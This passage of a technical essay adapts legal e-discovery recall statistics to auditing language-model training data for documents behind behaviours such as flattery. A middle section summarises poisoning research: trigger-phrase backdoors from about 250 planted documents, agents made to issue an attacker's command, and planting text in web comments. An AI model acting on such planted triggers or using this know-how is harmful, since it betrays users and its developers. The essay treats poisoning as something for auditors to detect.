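recall ≈ *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the number of responsive documents in the sample that the search found, and *b* is the number it missed. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents and a sample of 1,600, of which the reader judges 400 to be responsive. The review had found 350 of these and missed 50, so estimated recall is 87.5%, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The method works well in this example because a quarter of the collection is responsive. If only one document in 1,000 were responsive, a sample of the same size would probably contain one or two, too few for a useful estimate.

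An **elusion sample** comes only from the discarded documents:

recall ≈ *F* / (*F* + *D* × *e*)

*F* is the number of documents the review marked as responsive, *D* is the number it discarded, and *e* is the elusion in the sample. This method takes the least reading because it doesn't check the review's count of responsive documents.

A **stratified sample** divides the collection into groups according to what happened to each document and samples every group separately. With three groups of sizes *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃,

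recall ≈ *N*₁*p*₁ / (*N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + *N*₃*p*₃)

The first group contains the documents the review marked responsive, the second contains those a person read and rejected, and the third contains those nobody read. Each *p* is the share of that group's sample that the reader judges responsive.

Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recommend stratified samples of 400, 400 and 1,600 documents. The largest sample comes from the unread documents because responsive documents are usually rarest there. If a keyword search has already excluded some documents, they add a sample of 1,600 from those. Grossman and Cormack have a commercial interest in the field because they own the trademark "Continuous Active Learning" for a kind of technology-assisted review (TAR) and a patent on a variant of it, but their formula works the same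 way for any product.

### Low elusion with low recall

In another example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a collection has 1,000,000 documents, 100,000 of them responsive. A review marks 100,000 documents as responsive, but only 55,000 of them are. Of the 900,000 documents it discards, 45,000 are responsive. Elusion is only 5%, but recall is 55% because so many documents were discarded.

The elusion formula would overstate recall in this case, because it counts all 100,000 marked documents as correct. A third method does even worse. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, describe litigants who estimate the number of responsive documents before the review starts and stop when they have marked 70% as many. Applied to the same collection, the methods give these results:

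| Method | Calculation | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Documents marked, compared with an advance estimate | 100,000 / 100,000 | 100% |
| Elusion sample alone | 100,000 / (100,000 + 45,000) | 69% |
| Samples of both marked and discarded documents | 55,000 / (55,000 + 45,000) | 55% |

### Documents that reviewers wrongly reject

An elusion sample often leaves out some of the discarded documents. Many reviews use continuous TAR, also called TAR 2.0, in which a classifier sends its highest-scoring documents to human reviewers, learns from their decisions and ranks the remaining documents again. The review stops when the reviewers are finding few new responsive documents. By then they have read and rejected many documents, but the usual elusion sample covers only documents that nobody read.

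If a reviewer wrongly rejects a responsive document, the other side never receives it and the elusion sample cannot include it. The classifier also learns from the mistake, so it may score similar documents lower.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* works through a hypothetical review of 5 million documents, using sample sizes that follow a design courts have sometimes ordered.

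| | Marked responsive | Read and rejected | Never read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 | 690 |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |

The elusion sample alone gives a recall of 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three groups, it is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. (The article's own table gives the last total as 530,000, but its figures add up to 605,000, which is also the number it uses to calculate recall.)

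Nearly all of this drop comes from the rejected documents. Correcting only for the documents wrongly marked as responsive would lower recall from 76% to 74%. The example assumes that the reviewers were wrong about 40% of the documents they rejected, which is a lot. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, is an executive at the e-discovery company ILS and has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who generally benefit from stricter tests of a defendant's search. Grossman and Cormack suggest that a 10% error rate is more typical. At that rate, recall would be 59%, so the elusion sample would still overstate it by 17 percentage points.

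### Comparisons on real documents

#### The Irish insurance case

In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of estimate during a lawsuit. The administrators of a failed Irish insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion and had more than 300 million documents to search, of which the comparison used 169,000. ACEDS quotes five results in which the elusion estimate of recall was between 16 and 36 percentage points higher than the stratified estimate. The largest gap was between an elusion estimate of 91% and a stratified estimate of 55%.

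Harbison and colleagues, the same five researchers, published a fuller set of results. Experienced barristers reviewed the documents for ten broad categories, and the researchers had time to run a stratified test on six of them. They ran each elusion test twice, once with the barristers who had done the review and once with a different pair.

| Category | Stratified estimate | Elusion, same readers | Elusion, different readers |
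|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

The elusion estimates were usually, but not always, higher. They also depended heavily on who did the reading. For category 9, one pair's reading implied a recall of 91% and the other's implied 40%. In a tenth category, which had no stratified test, the two figures were 89% and 15%. The stratified figures are also somewhat uncertain, since what appears to be category 3 has a recall of 88% here but 69% in the results that ACEDS quotes.

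Harbison and colleagues suggest that readers of an elusion sample may use a narrower standard than the reviewers did, perhaps without noticing, because every document they call responsive lowers the review's estimated recall. The definition of category 6 was so vague that readers could justify rejecting almost everything in the sample. The two elusion tests for that category gave recall estimates of 98% and 100%.

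The researchers had an interest in the outcome. Grossman and Cormack were testing their own software against a commercial product, which ACEDS identifies as Relativity's. The other three worked for Grant Thornton Ireland, according to Austin (2024), and the administrators needed an Irish court to accept Grossman and Cormack's software. That software had higher recall in all six categories. But the table compares different tests of the commercial product, so its main lesson does not depend on which software was better.

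#### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, by Robert Keeling and three colleagues. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, they ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In one, 24 people spent a total of 1,123 hours using Relativity's version of continuous TAR. In the other, a lawyer spent 18 hours using aiR for Review, a Relativity product in which a language model classifies the documents.

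The elusion sample for the human team contained no responsive documents, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how either review had marked them. He judged 73 to be responsive, and the team had found 64% of those.

Both figures can be correct. The classifier left no detectable responsive documents among those that nobody read, but the reviewers rejected many of the responsive documents it sent them. The 64% is uncertain because the sample contained only 73 responsive documents. If it represents 47 of the 73, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 74%, still far below 100%.

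The language model found 88% of the 73. That result is useful to Relativity, and a low score for human reviewers makes the newer product look better. Relativity's promotional page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, offers the study to potential customers and advertises a 98% reduction in review hours. Keeling also described the study on Relativity's blog, in *Results Are In*. A third company, Cimplifi, supported the work and calls itself a "neutral participant" in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026).

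On the other hand, the result contradicts Keeling's earlier position. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) argued that human lawyers were superior at document review. The Redgrave study also says that the 64% reflects this particular team and its procedures, not continuous TAR in general. The study is good evidence that an elusion sample can miss a serious failure, but not good evidence of how often this happens.

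### How far readers can be trusted

A stratified sample avoids leaving out rejected documents, but someone still has to judge what is in it. Grossman and Cormack cite three studies in which human reviewers averaged 59%, 50% and 52% recall. In the first, individual results ranged from 25% to 80%.

Some of these errors are differences of opinion. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, each team marks as responsive no more than about 70% of the documents that the other does. A careful human review may therefore score no higher than about 70% estimated recall when another careful person checks it.

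The Irish barristers disagreed even though they had the same briefing. In one four-person review, Harbison and colleagues recorded the share of each batch that each reviewer marked relevant. At the same point in the review, the shares were 3%, 25%, 59% and 100%. The reviewer at 100% had gradually adopted a broader idea of relevance and kept finding "relevant" documents long after the others had finished.

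Most of the disagreements between reviewers were not about borderline cases. When pairs of reviewers rated documents for one category on a four-point scale, their ratings differed by at least two points on 20% of the documents. Checks by solicitors who knew the case well did not resolve the disagreements, because the solicitors disagreed with the reviewers about as often as the reviewers disagreed with each other.

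These disagreements make it important that the reader of the sample is independent of the review. A review scored against its own decisions would have a recall of 100%. If someone changed 30% of its responsive markings to non-responsive, the altered review would still score 70% against the original decisions. Grossman and Cormack calculate that it would score at most 49% against an independent reader who agreed with only 70% of the original decisions.

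*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) reports that litigants often use the same reviewers' decisions to train the classifier, to decide when to stop and to check the result. An auditor would make a similar mistake by using one LLM judge both to select documents and to grade the sample. If the judge does not recognise a subtle kind of flattery, it will miss that flattery both times, and the estimate of recall will be too high.

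Grossman and Cormack propose a useful check, though they said in 2020 that nobody had yet used it. Two teams independently read the same sample. The first team's decisions serve as the standard, and the second team's score against that standard shows how well a competent human review would do. A search that scores 65% looks much better if the second team scores 66% than if that team scores 90%.

### Blinding and second looks

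A reader who knows that a document came from the discarded pile may be more inclined to reject it. Grossman and Cormack therefore shuffle the samples together and hide each document's group, its earlier marking and the classifier's score. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend a blind first reading. If the reader's decision differs from the original one, the reader then looks at the document again, knowing the original decision, and may change the new one. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend logging every such change.

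A second look at the documents on which the reader and the review disagreed can correct real mistakes, but every change it produces raises the estimated recall. If the reader first called a document responsive and now agrees with the review's rejection, there is one fewer missed document. If the reader first rejected a document and now agrees with the review that it is responsive, there is one more found document. Documents that both got wrong never get a second look, so no corrections lower the estimate.

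In the earlier sample, the search found 350 responsive documents and missed 50. If a second look reclassified 10 of those 50 as not responsive, recall would rise from 87.5% to 89.7%. An auditor who uses a second look should report both figures, which is easy with the log that Ahmadia and colleagues recommend.

In a similar exercise after the blind reading, the Redgrave study's expert saw the language model's reasoning about documents he had rejected. Cameron reports that, out of 151 close calls, the expert changed his mind about 10 and called another 6 borderline. If he was right to change those 10, he had originally missed 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. The human team's recall could then be from 57% to 69%, depending on how many of the 10 it had found.

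Cameron objects that nobody tested whether the model could also have persuaded the expert to reject documents he had accepted, and that no second expert judged whether the model was right or merely persuasive. LLM judges can explain their scores just as fluently, so an auditor should record a human reader's decision before showing them any explanation.

### Searches with several stages

Many searches narrow the collection more than once. If a search has three stages with recalls *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, its overall recall is

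*r* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 responsive documents, and each stage keeps 70% of those that reach it. A keyword search keeps 700, a classifier passes on 490 of these, and reviewers correctly mark 343. Overall recall is 34%, although no single stage seems especially bad. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if each stage kept 85%, overall recall would be 61%, and that dropping the keyword search would raise it to 72%. They advise against filtering by keyword before classification unless cost or practical limits make it necessary.

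The formula is exact only if each stage's recall refers to the documents that reach that stage. Someone might test an LLM judge on obvious examples of flattery, find a recall of 95%, and then use the judge on search results full of subtle examples. Multiplying by 95% would then overestimate the search's overall recall.

Reporting only the best stage can also make a search look more complete than it was. If a semantic search returns 60% of the flattering answers in a training set and a judge recognises 80% of those, the auditor has found 48% of the total. The judge's 80% is accurate, but an audit report that gave only that figure would overstate how much the auditor had found.

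### A hypothetical audit

Suppose an auditor has 1,000,000 training documents and wants to find the answers that flatter the user. A semantic search flags 10,000 documents, leaving the other 990,000 unread. An LLM judge confirms 2,000 of the flagged documents and rejects 8,000. The auditor draws a sample from each of the three groups, shuffles the samples together and asks an independent person to read them blind.

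| Group | Documents | Sample | Flattering answers in the sample | Estimated flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and confirmed | 2,000 | 500 | 450 | 1,800 |
| Flagged and rejected | 8,000 | 500 | 50 | 800 |
| Never flagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 504 | 4,580 |

Estimated recall is 1,800 / 4,580, or about 39%. An elusion sample of the never-flagged documents would have given a recall estimate of 2,000 / (2,000 + 1,980), or about 50%. Elusion in that group is only 0.2%, but the group contains more flattering answers than the search found.

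The table also shows that the semantic search missed more flattering answers than the judge did. The search flagged about 2,600 of the 4,580, a recall of 57%, and the judge confirmed 1,800 of those 2,600, or 69%. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall recall of 39% again. A perfect search would raise overall recall to 69%, while a perfect judge would raise it only to 57%.

#### How uncertain the estimate is

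The estimate for the never-flagged group is based on only four documents. If the reader had found five, it would rise by 495 and overall recall would fall to 35%. The 95% confidence interval for the number of flattering answers in the group is roughly 540 to 5,060. This puts recall between about 24% and 57%, before counting the smaller uncertainty in the other two groups.

The 50% from the elusion sample falls inside this range, but that doesn't validate it. The estimate depends on the same four documents, and its own range would be about 28% to 79%. The elusion formula also ignores the judge's mistakes, so it gives a higher recall than the stratified formula whatever the true number of never-flagged answers.

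#### What to do with the missed documents

The auditor should also read the missed answers closely. Grossman and Cormack point out that most responsive documents in a typical case are similar and only marginally important, while a few unusual ones may matter a great deal. A review that misses all the unusual ones is inadequate, even if its recall is high. If the search query described only praise for the user's character, and all four never-flagged answers praise the user's code, the auditor has found a gap that the recall figure does not show.

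The auditor can use those four answers as new queries, just as lawyers use missed documents to resume training a classifier. Measuring the improved search would then require a fresh sample. The search will almost certainly find the four answers it uses as queries, so counting them again would overstate its recall.

#### Which recall this measures

The 39% is the recall of documents that show the behaviour, because the person reading the samples judged only whether each answer was flattering. Recall of the documents that caused the behaviour remains unknown, however large the samples are.

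## Sampling when the documents sought are rare

In the hypothetical audit, flattering answers made up nearly 0.5% of the collection, but the sample of never-flagged documents contained only four. Documents behind an unwanted behaviour can be far rarer. The rarer they are, the more documents the auditor has to read to find even one, and at the scale of pretraining data that number runs into the millions.

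### What the figure of 385 means

Lawyers often say that a sample of about 385 documents gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The figure comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion *p* from a random sample:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05²

The required sample is largest when *p* is 50%, at 384.2 documents, or 385 rounded up. Recall is a share of the responsive documents only, so non-responsive documents in the sample don't help to estimate it. The sample therefore needs 385 responsive documents, and Ahmadia and colleagues describe it as a common misconception that 385 documents of any kind are enough. Finding that many means reading about 1,540 documents if a quarter of the collection is responsive, 19,250 if 2% is, and 385,000 if 0.1% is.

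Their example has 500,000 documents. An initial random sample gives an estimated prevalence of about 2%, or 10,000 responsive documents. The review marks 8,500 documents as responsive and discards the other 491,500. A reader then samples 1,500 of the discarded documents and finds 10 responsive ones.

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Elusion | 10 / 1,500 = 0.67% | 0.35% to 1.2% |
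| Responsive documents missed | 3,290 | 1,720 to 5,900 |
| Recall | (10,000 − 3,290) / 10,000 = 67% | 41% to 83% |

After reading 1,500 documents, the reader can't tell whether the review found most of the responsive documents or fewer than half. The interval is wide because a small count varies a lot by chance, typically by about its square root, so a count of 10 could easily have been 7 or 13. Quadrupling the sample to 6,000 documents would produce about 40 hits and roughly halve the width of the interval.

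Even the range of 41% to 83% is too narrow, because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 responsive documents as known when it is an estimate. Suppose that estimate came from a first sample of 1,500 documents, 30 of them responsive. The collection could then plausibly hold between 7,000 and 14,000 responsive documents. With 3,290 missed, recall would be 53% if the total were 7,000 and 77% if it were 14,000, before allowing for any error in the 3,290.

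Ahmadia and colleagues suggest either reading a larger sample or accepting the wide interval and reporting it openly. They also give a rule for samples that contain no responsive documents.

### The rule of three

A sample with no hits doesn't prove that the discarded pile is clean, but it does limit how many of the documents sought can be in there. If a share *p* of the pile is of the kind sought, a random document is of some other kind with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* documents in a sample are of other kinds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true share is below *p*, the auditor needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

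(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So if 150 sampled documents contain no hits, we can be 95% confident that the share is below 2%, and if 300 contain none, that it is below 1%.

That can sound more reassuring than it is. If the reader in the example had sampled 300 discarded documents and found none responsive, up to 1% of the 491,500 discarded could still be responsive. That is 4,915 documents, nearly half of the 10,000 responsive documents in the collection, so recall could be as low as 51%.

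Training data is much harder to sample. Of the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data, 220 teach the model who made it, or about one in 4,300. An auditor who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one would need a random sample of about 12,800 prompts. Reading that sample at 20 documents an hour would take 640 hours and turn up three of the 220 on average. A sample with 385 hits would be impossible, because the dataset contains only 220 such prompts.

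### How few documents can matter

Experiments on poisoning, in which someone plants documents to give a model a hidden behaviour, suggest that even documents this rare can affect a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that number of tokens per parameter.

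The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and treated an increase of 50 as a sign of noticeable damage.

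The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned an existing chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

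Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish behaviour would survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more complicated behaviour would, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then post-trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poison was meant to make an agent issue an attacker's command when it saw a trigger. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the prompts on which it issued the command at least once.

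With 250 poisoned documents, the rate was zero in all five runs. With 2,500, one 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. An agent of the same size reached only 0.8% with 50,000 documents. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since each figure comes from a single run. So 250 documents are not always enough. They were enough to make models produce gibberish when tested straight after pretraining, but not to make them issue a command after further training.

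Some behaviours take far fewer documents to produce. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that 10 poisoned examples, 1% of a fine-tuning set, produced the intended bias in 38.8% of tests on average across 12 models. By contrast, a general loss of quality seems to depend on the share of bad data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's perplexity on clean text rose approximately as a power of the poisoned share. An auditor tracing a narrow habit therefore has more reason to worry about tiny numbers of documents than one tracing generally poor writing.

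Planted documents could plausibly reach a real training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of crawled pages, more documents than Wikipedia contributes to a typical pretraining set.

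In their training experiments, comments favouring one company over a rival shifted the models' preferences, but clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with larger agents more likely to issue the command after post-training. The behaviours and training methods differed too much to say which result would hold for a current commercial model.

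If 250 poisoned documents can matter, an auditor may want to show that fewer than 250 remain among a billion. By the rule of three, the auditor would have to read a random sample of 12 million documents and find no poisoned ones. For Olmo 3's 3.87 billion pretraining documents, the sample would be about 46 million. Reading 12 million documents at 20 an hour would take one person 600,000 hours. These figures assume that the reader recognises every poisoned document. A reader who misses 30% of them would need a sample of about 17 million instead of 12 million.

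Documents that cause unwanted behaviour by accident may be easier to find than poisoned ones, because nobody designed them to work in small numbers. But an auditor can't assume this in advance, and random sampling alone has almost no chance of working at this scale. The alternatives require less human reading but rely on assumptions that random sampling avoids.

### Planting known documents

An auditor can estimate a search's recall by adding documents of the kind sought to the collection and counting how many the search recovers. If the auditor plants 100 flattering answers and the search returns 80 of them, estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. Planting 385 would bring the margin of error below 5 points, however rare the real flattering answers are.

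If the search also returned 1,200 real flattering answers, the auditor would estimate that the collection holds 1,500 and that the search missed 300. These estimates are correct only if real answers are as easy to find as planted ones. If the real ones are subtler and the search finds only 40% of them, the collection holds 3,000 and the search missed 1,800, but the auditor could not detect the mistake from the count of planted documents.

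The experiments by Hu and colleagues show how this could go wrong. They wrote two kinds of poisoned document. One imitated a conversation in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the attacker's command. The other mentioned the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. A search for chat formatting would find the conversations easily and miss the prose. Yet in one comparison, with poison making up 0.1% of the training data, the agent issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the poison was prose and on only 3.2% when it was conversations. An auditor who tested the search by planting only conversations would therefore measure high recall, even though the search missed the more effective documents.

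The choice of search method can matter as much as the choice of document. In tests by Li and colleagues, for instance, the influence method LESS did well with ordinary harmful examples but badly with examples that taught a hidden trigger. It would make sense to plant several kinds of document, written by someone who did not design the search, and report recall for each kind.

When testing keyword or semantic search, the auditor can add the planted documents to a copy of the data after training, because these methods need only the text. Influence functions use gradients, which also depend on what the model has already learned. A document the model never trained on will probably have a larger gradient than a similar one it did train on, which could make planted documents unrealistically easy to find. To test influence functions fairly, the developer would have to plant the documents before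 training and accept any effect they have on the model.

### Comparing two independent searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. The same calculation, known as capture and recapture, works for documents. Suppose one search finds *a* documents of the kind sought, another finds *b*, and *m* documents appear in both. If the second search is as likely to find a document that the first one found as any other, then *m* / *a* is the recall of the second search. The total number of documents sought is then

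*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

For example, a keyword search finds 60 flattering answers and a semantic search finds 50, with 30 in common. The semantic search finds half of the keyword search's answers, so its recall is about 50%, and its 50 answers imply a total of about 100. Together the two searches find 80 different answers, so their combined recall is about 80%. A person has to check every result first, because wrong hits raise the two searches' counts more than the overlap, which makes the estimated total too large.

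The method depends on the two searches being independent, and two searches for the same thing rarely are. Suppose there are 1,000 flattering answers, half blunt and half subtle. Each search finds 80% of the blunt ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and the searches are independent within each half.

| | Blunt | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Found by each search | 400 | 50 | 450 |
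| Found by both | 320 | 5 | 325 |
| Found by at least one | 480 | 95 | 575 |

The formula gives 450 × 450 / 325, or about 623 answers in all. The auditor would report a combined recall of 575 / 623, or 92%, when the true figure is 57.5%. A third search with the same weakness would not expose the error, because comparing it with either of the first two would give about 623 again. In the extreme case, running the same search twice would produce complete overlap and an estimated recall of 100%.

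A gradient method and an embedding method look like a better pair than two embedding models, since Schoenegger and Roth found almost no correlation between the rankings of the two kinds of method. But low correlation across all documents doesn't guarantee that two methods miss different documents of the kind sought. Where methods from different families did agree, Schoenegger and Roth found that part of the agreement appeared to come from shared wording and features of the prompt format. Both methods could therefore miss a document with unusual wording in an unusual format.

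If the two searches overlap too little, the estimated total will be too high. A search for flattery in English and one for flattery in French would have almost no documents in common, so the formula would give an enormous total and far too low a recall.

A random sample used as the second search is sure to be independent of the first. If the sample contains *b* documents of the kind sought and the first search had found *m* of them, *m* / *b* is the ordinary estimate of the first search's recall from a random sample of the whole collection. This estimate is weak when the documents are rare, because *b* is then close to zero. Replacing the random sample with a real search gives a usable overlap but no longer guarantees independence.

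### Sampling where scores are high

If a search method gives every document a score, the auditor can sample high-scoring documents more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a search has discarded a million documents. The auditor scores them with a different method, since the original one gave them all low scores, then splits them into two groups by score and reads 1,000 from each.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Hits | Estimated total | 95% upper limit |
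|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | about 650 |
| All others | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,970 |

An ordinary random sample of 2,000 documents would probably have contained only one or two hits, so the scores made the reading far more productive. Each hit in the top group stands for 10 documents, but each document read in the other group stands for 990, so a single hit there would have raised the estimated total from 500 to 1,490.

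The scores improve the estimate only for the high-scoring group. For the low-scoring group, the upper limit on missed documents still comes from the rule of three. To cut that limit from 2,970 to about 300, the auditor would have to read 9,900 of the group's documents without a hit. Skipping the group altogether means assuming that it contains none of the documents sought, which is why Blair and Maron's recall figures are upper limits.

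Ahmadia and colleagues recommend sampling across the whole range of scores to find a classifier's blind spots. They also say that a simple random sample is enough for most lawsuits. Relying on a simple random sample is reasonable at a prevalence of 10%, but much less so at one in 4,300.

### Having a judge read everything

An LLM judge can avoid sampling error by reading the entire collection. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading 940,000 SFT examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $94, and reading Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens would cost about $593,000. The judge's mistakes are a bigger problem, because even a low false-alarm rate produces a huge number of false alarms when nearly every document is irrelevant.

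Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the documents sought and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | SFT data | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 940,000 | 1 billion |
| Of the kind sought | 220 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 198 | 225 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 940 | about 1,000,000 |
| Time to check at 20 an hour | 57 hours | 50,000 hours |

One person could check all the SFT documents the judge flagged in less than two weeks of work. For the pretraining data, the judge would need a false alarm rate of about one in a million to leave a similar amount of work. A slower, more accurate judge could reread the million flagged documents, but any document it wrongly rejected would lower recall further.

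The 90% recall is hard to confirm because the documents the judge missed are scattered among all the others. Measuring it requires known examples, which usually means planting some and again assuming that they resemble the real ones.

Even an accurate judge would find only the documents that show a behaviour. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* used LLM judges, probes and gradient methods to choose which SFT documents to remove. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing them at random.

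### When to stop searching

Many searches have no natural end. In continuous TAR, reviewers keep reading the documents that the classifier ranks highest, and an auditor can always try another query. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) showed in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that the usual ways of deciding when to stop are biased, and derived unbiased rules.

In a common approach, someone labels a random sample of the collection before the review starts. The team then tracks what share of the sample's relevant documents the review has reached, and stops as soon as that share meets the target. This can end the review too soon, because the share can meet the target by chance if the sample's relevant documents rank slightly earlier than the rest.

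Lewis and colleagues give a case in which every document is relevant and the target recall is 50%. If the sample contains 10 documents, the review stops when it reaches the fifth. Ten random points divide a long ranking into 11 gaps of equal average length, so the fifth falls on average 5/11 of the way through. Average recall is therefore about 45%.

#### A rule with a guarantee

Their solution is to decide in advance how many of the sampled relevant documents the review must reach, and to set that number high enough to allow for luck. Suppose the review has so far found exactly a share *t* of all relevant documents. Each of the *r* relevant documents in the sample then has probability *t* of being among those found. The rule uses the smallest number *j* for which

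Σ C(*r*, *k*) *t*ᵏ (1 − *t*)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05, summed from *k* = *j* to *r*

Here C(*r*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *r*. The sum is the chance that the review would already have reached *j* or more of the sampled documents. Since that chance is at most 5%, a review that stops when it reaches the *j*th sampled document has a recall of at least *t* with 95% confidence.

With a recall target of 80%, the smallest usable sample has 14 relevant documents, and the review must find all of them. The chance of finding all 14 by the time recall reaches 80% is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 it would be 5.5%, just over the limit. The table shows how many relevant documents the review must find in larger samples, and how many random documents someone would have to label, on average, to obtain each sample.

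| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Documents to label at 2% prevalence | Documents to label at 220 in 940,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 (100%) | 700 | 60,000 |
| 30 | 28 (93%) | 1,500 | 128,000 |
| 50 | 45 (90%) | 2,500 | 214,000 |
| 158 | 135 (85%) | 7,900 | 675,000 |
| 457 | 380 (83%) | 22,850 | more than exist |

A larger sample can save work overall. If the sample contains only 14 relevant documents, a single one that the classifier ranks near the bottom forces the team to read almost everything. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of news articles in nine categories. In one category, the longest of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much work with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30.

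The exception was a category with a prevalence of 0.24%, where finding each relevant document for the sample required labelling about 410 irrelevant ones. The smallest sample was cheapest there, partly because the classifier found all the relevant documents quickly. An auditor of training data would usually face even lower prevalence, so labelling would account for most of the cost.

Cormack and Grossman had earlier proposed a similar rule, under which a review stops once it has found 10 randomly chosen relevant documents. They calculated that this gives a recall of at least 70% with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues confirmed that the rule is valid and found a slightly higher recall, about 74%. But if one of the 10 was wrongly labelled relevant, the team may have to read most of the collection to reach it.

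Both rules work however the team chooses what to read next. An auditor could combine keyword search, influence functions and guesswork in any order, as long as the people searching don't know which documents are in the sample.

#### Repeated tests

Teams also commonly search until few new relevant documents turn up, then sample the unread ones. If the sample contains nothing relevant, they stop. Otherwise they use the sample to improve the classifier, continue searching and test again later. Lewis and colleagues object that every new test is another chance to pass by luck.

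Suppose 1% of the unread documents are relevant, and each test is a sample of 300. One test has a 5% chance of finding no relevant documents. If the team runs five tests and the share of relevant documents barely changes between them, the chance that at least one test finds none is about 22%. An auditor can correct for this by fixing the number of tests in advance and making each one stricter. With five tests, the chance of finding none would have to be 1% per test, which requires samples of about 460 documents.

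Practice does not seem to have changed much since. In 2026, Ahmadia and colleagues wrote that reviewers still typically stopped when they found few new responsive documents. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a final validation sample that was not used to train the classifier, which avoids the bias if the team tests only once. If the review fails and the team continues it, then tests again on a new sample, the problem of repeated tests returns.

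Ahmadia and colleagues also reject the idea that a review is complete whenever recall reaches a fixed figure such as 80%, because the right target depends on the case. Under the rule from Lewis and colleagues, the team can choose its own target but has to do so before the search begins.

For very rare documents, an auditor could use 14 planted documents as the sample instead of labelling 60,000 random ones. The arithmetic would be the same, but the 95% guarantee would apply to real documents only if the planted ones were as hard to find as a random selection of real ones.

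## Removing documents and retraining the model

An auditor can test whether suspected documents helped cause a behaviour by removing them and retraining the model. Several research groups ran this test on open models in 2026. The behaviour sometimes largely disappeared but often barely changed.

### How the removal test works

1. Rank the training documents by how much each one seems to contribute to the behaviour, using any search method.
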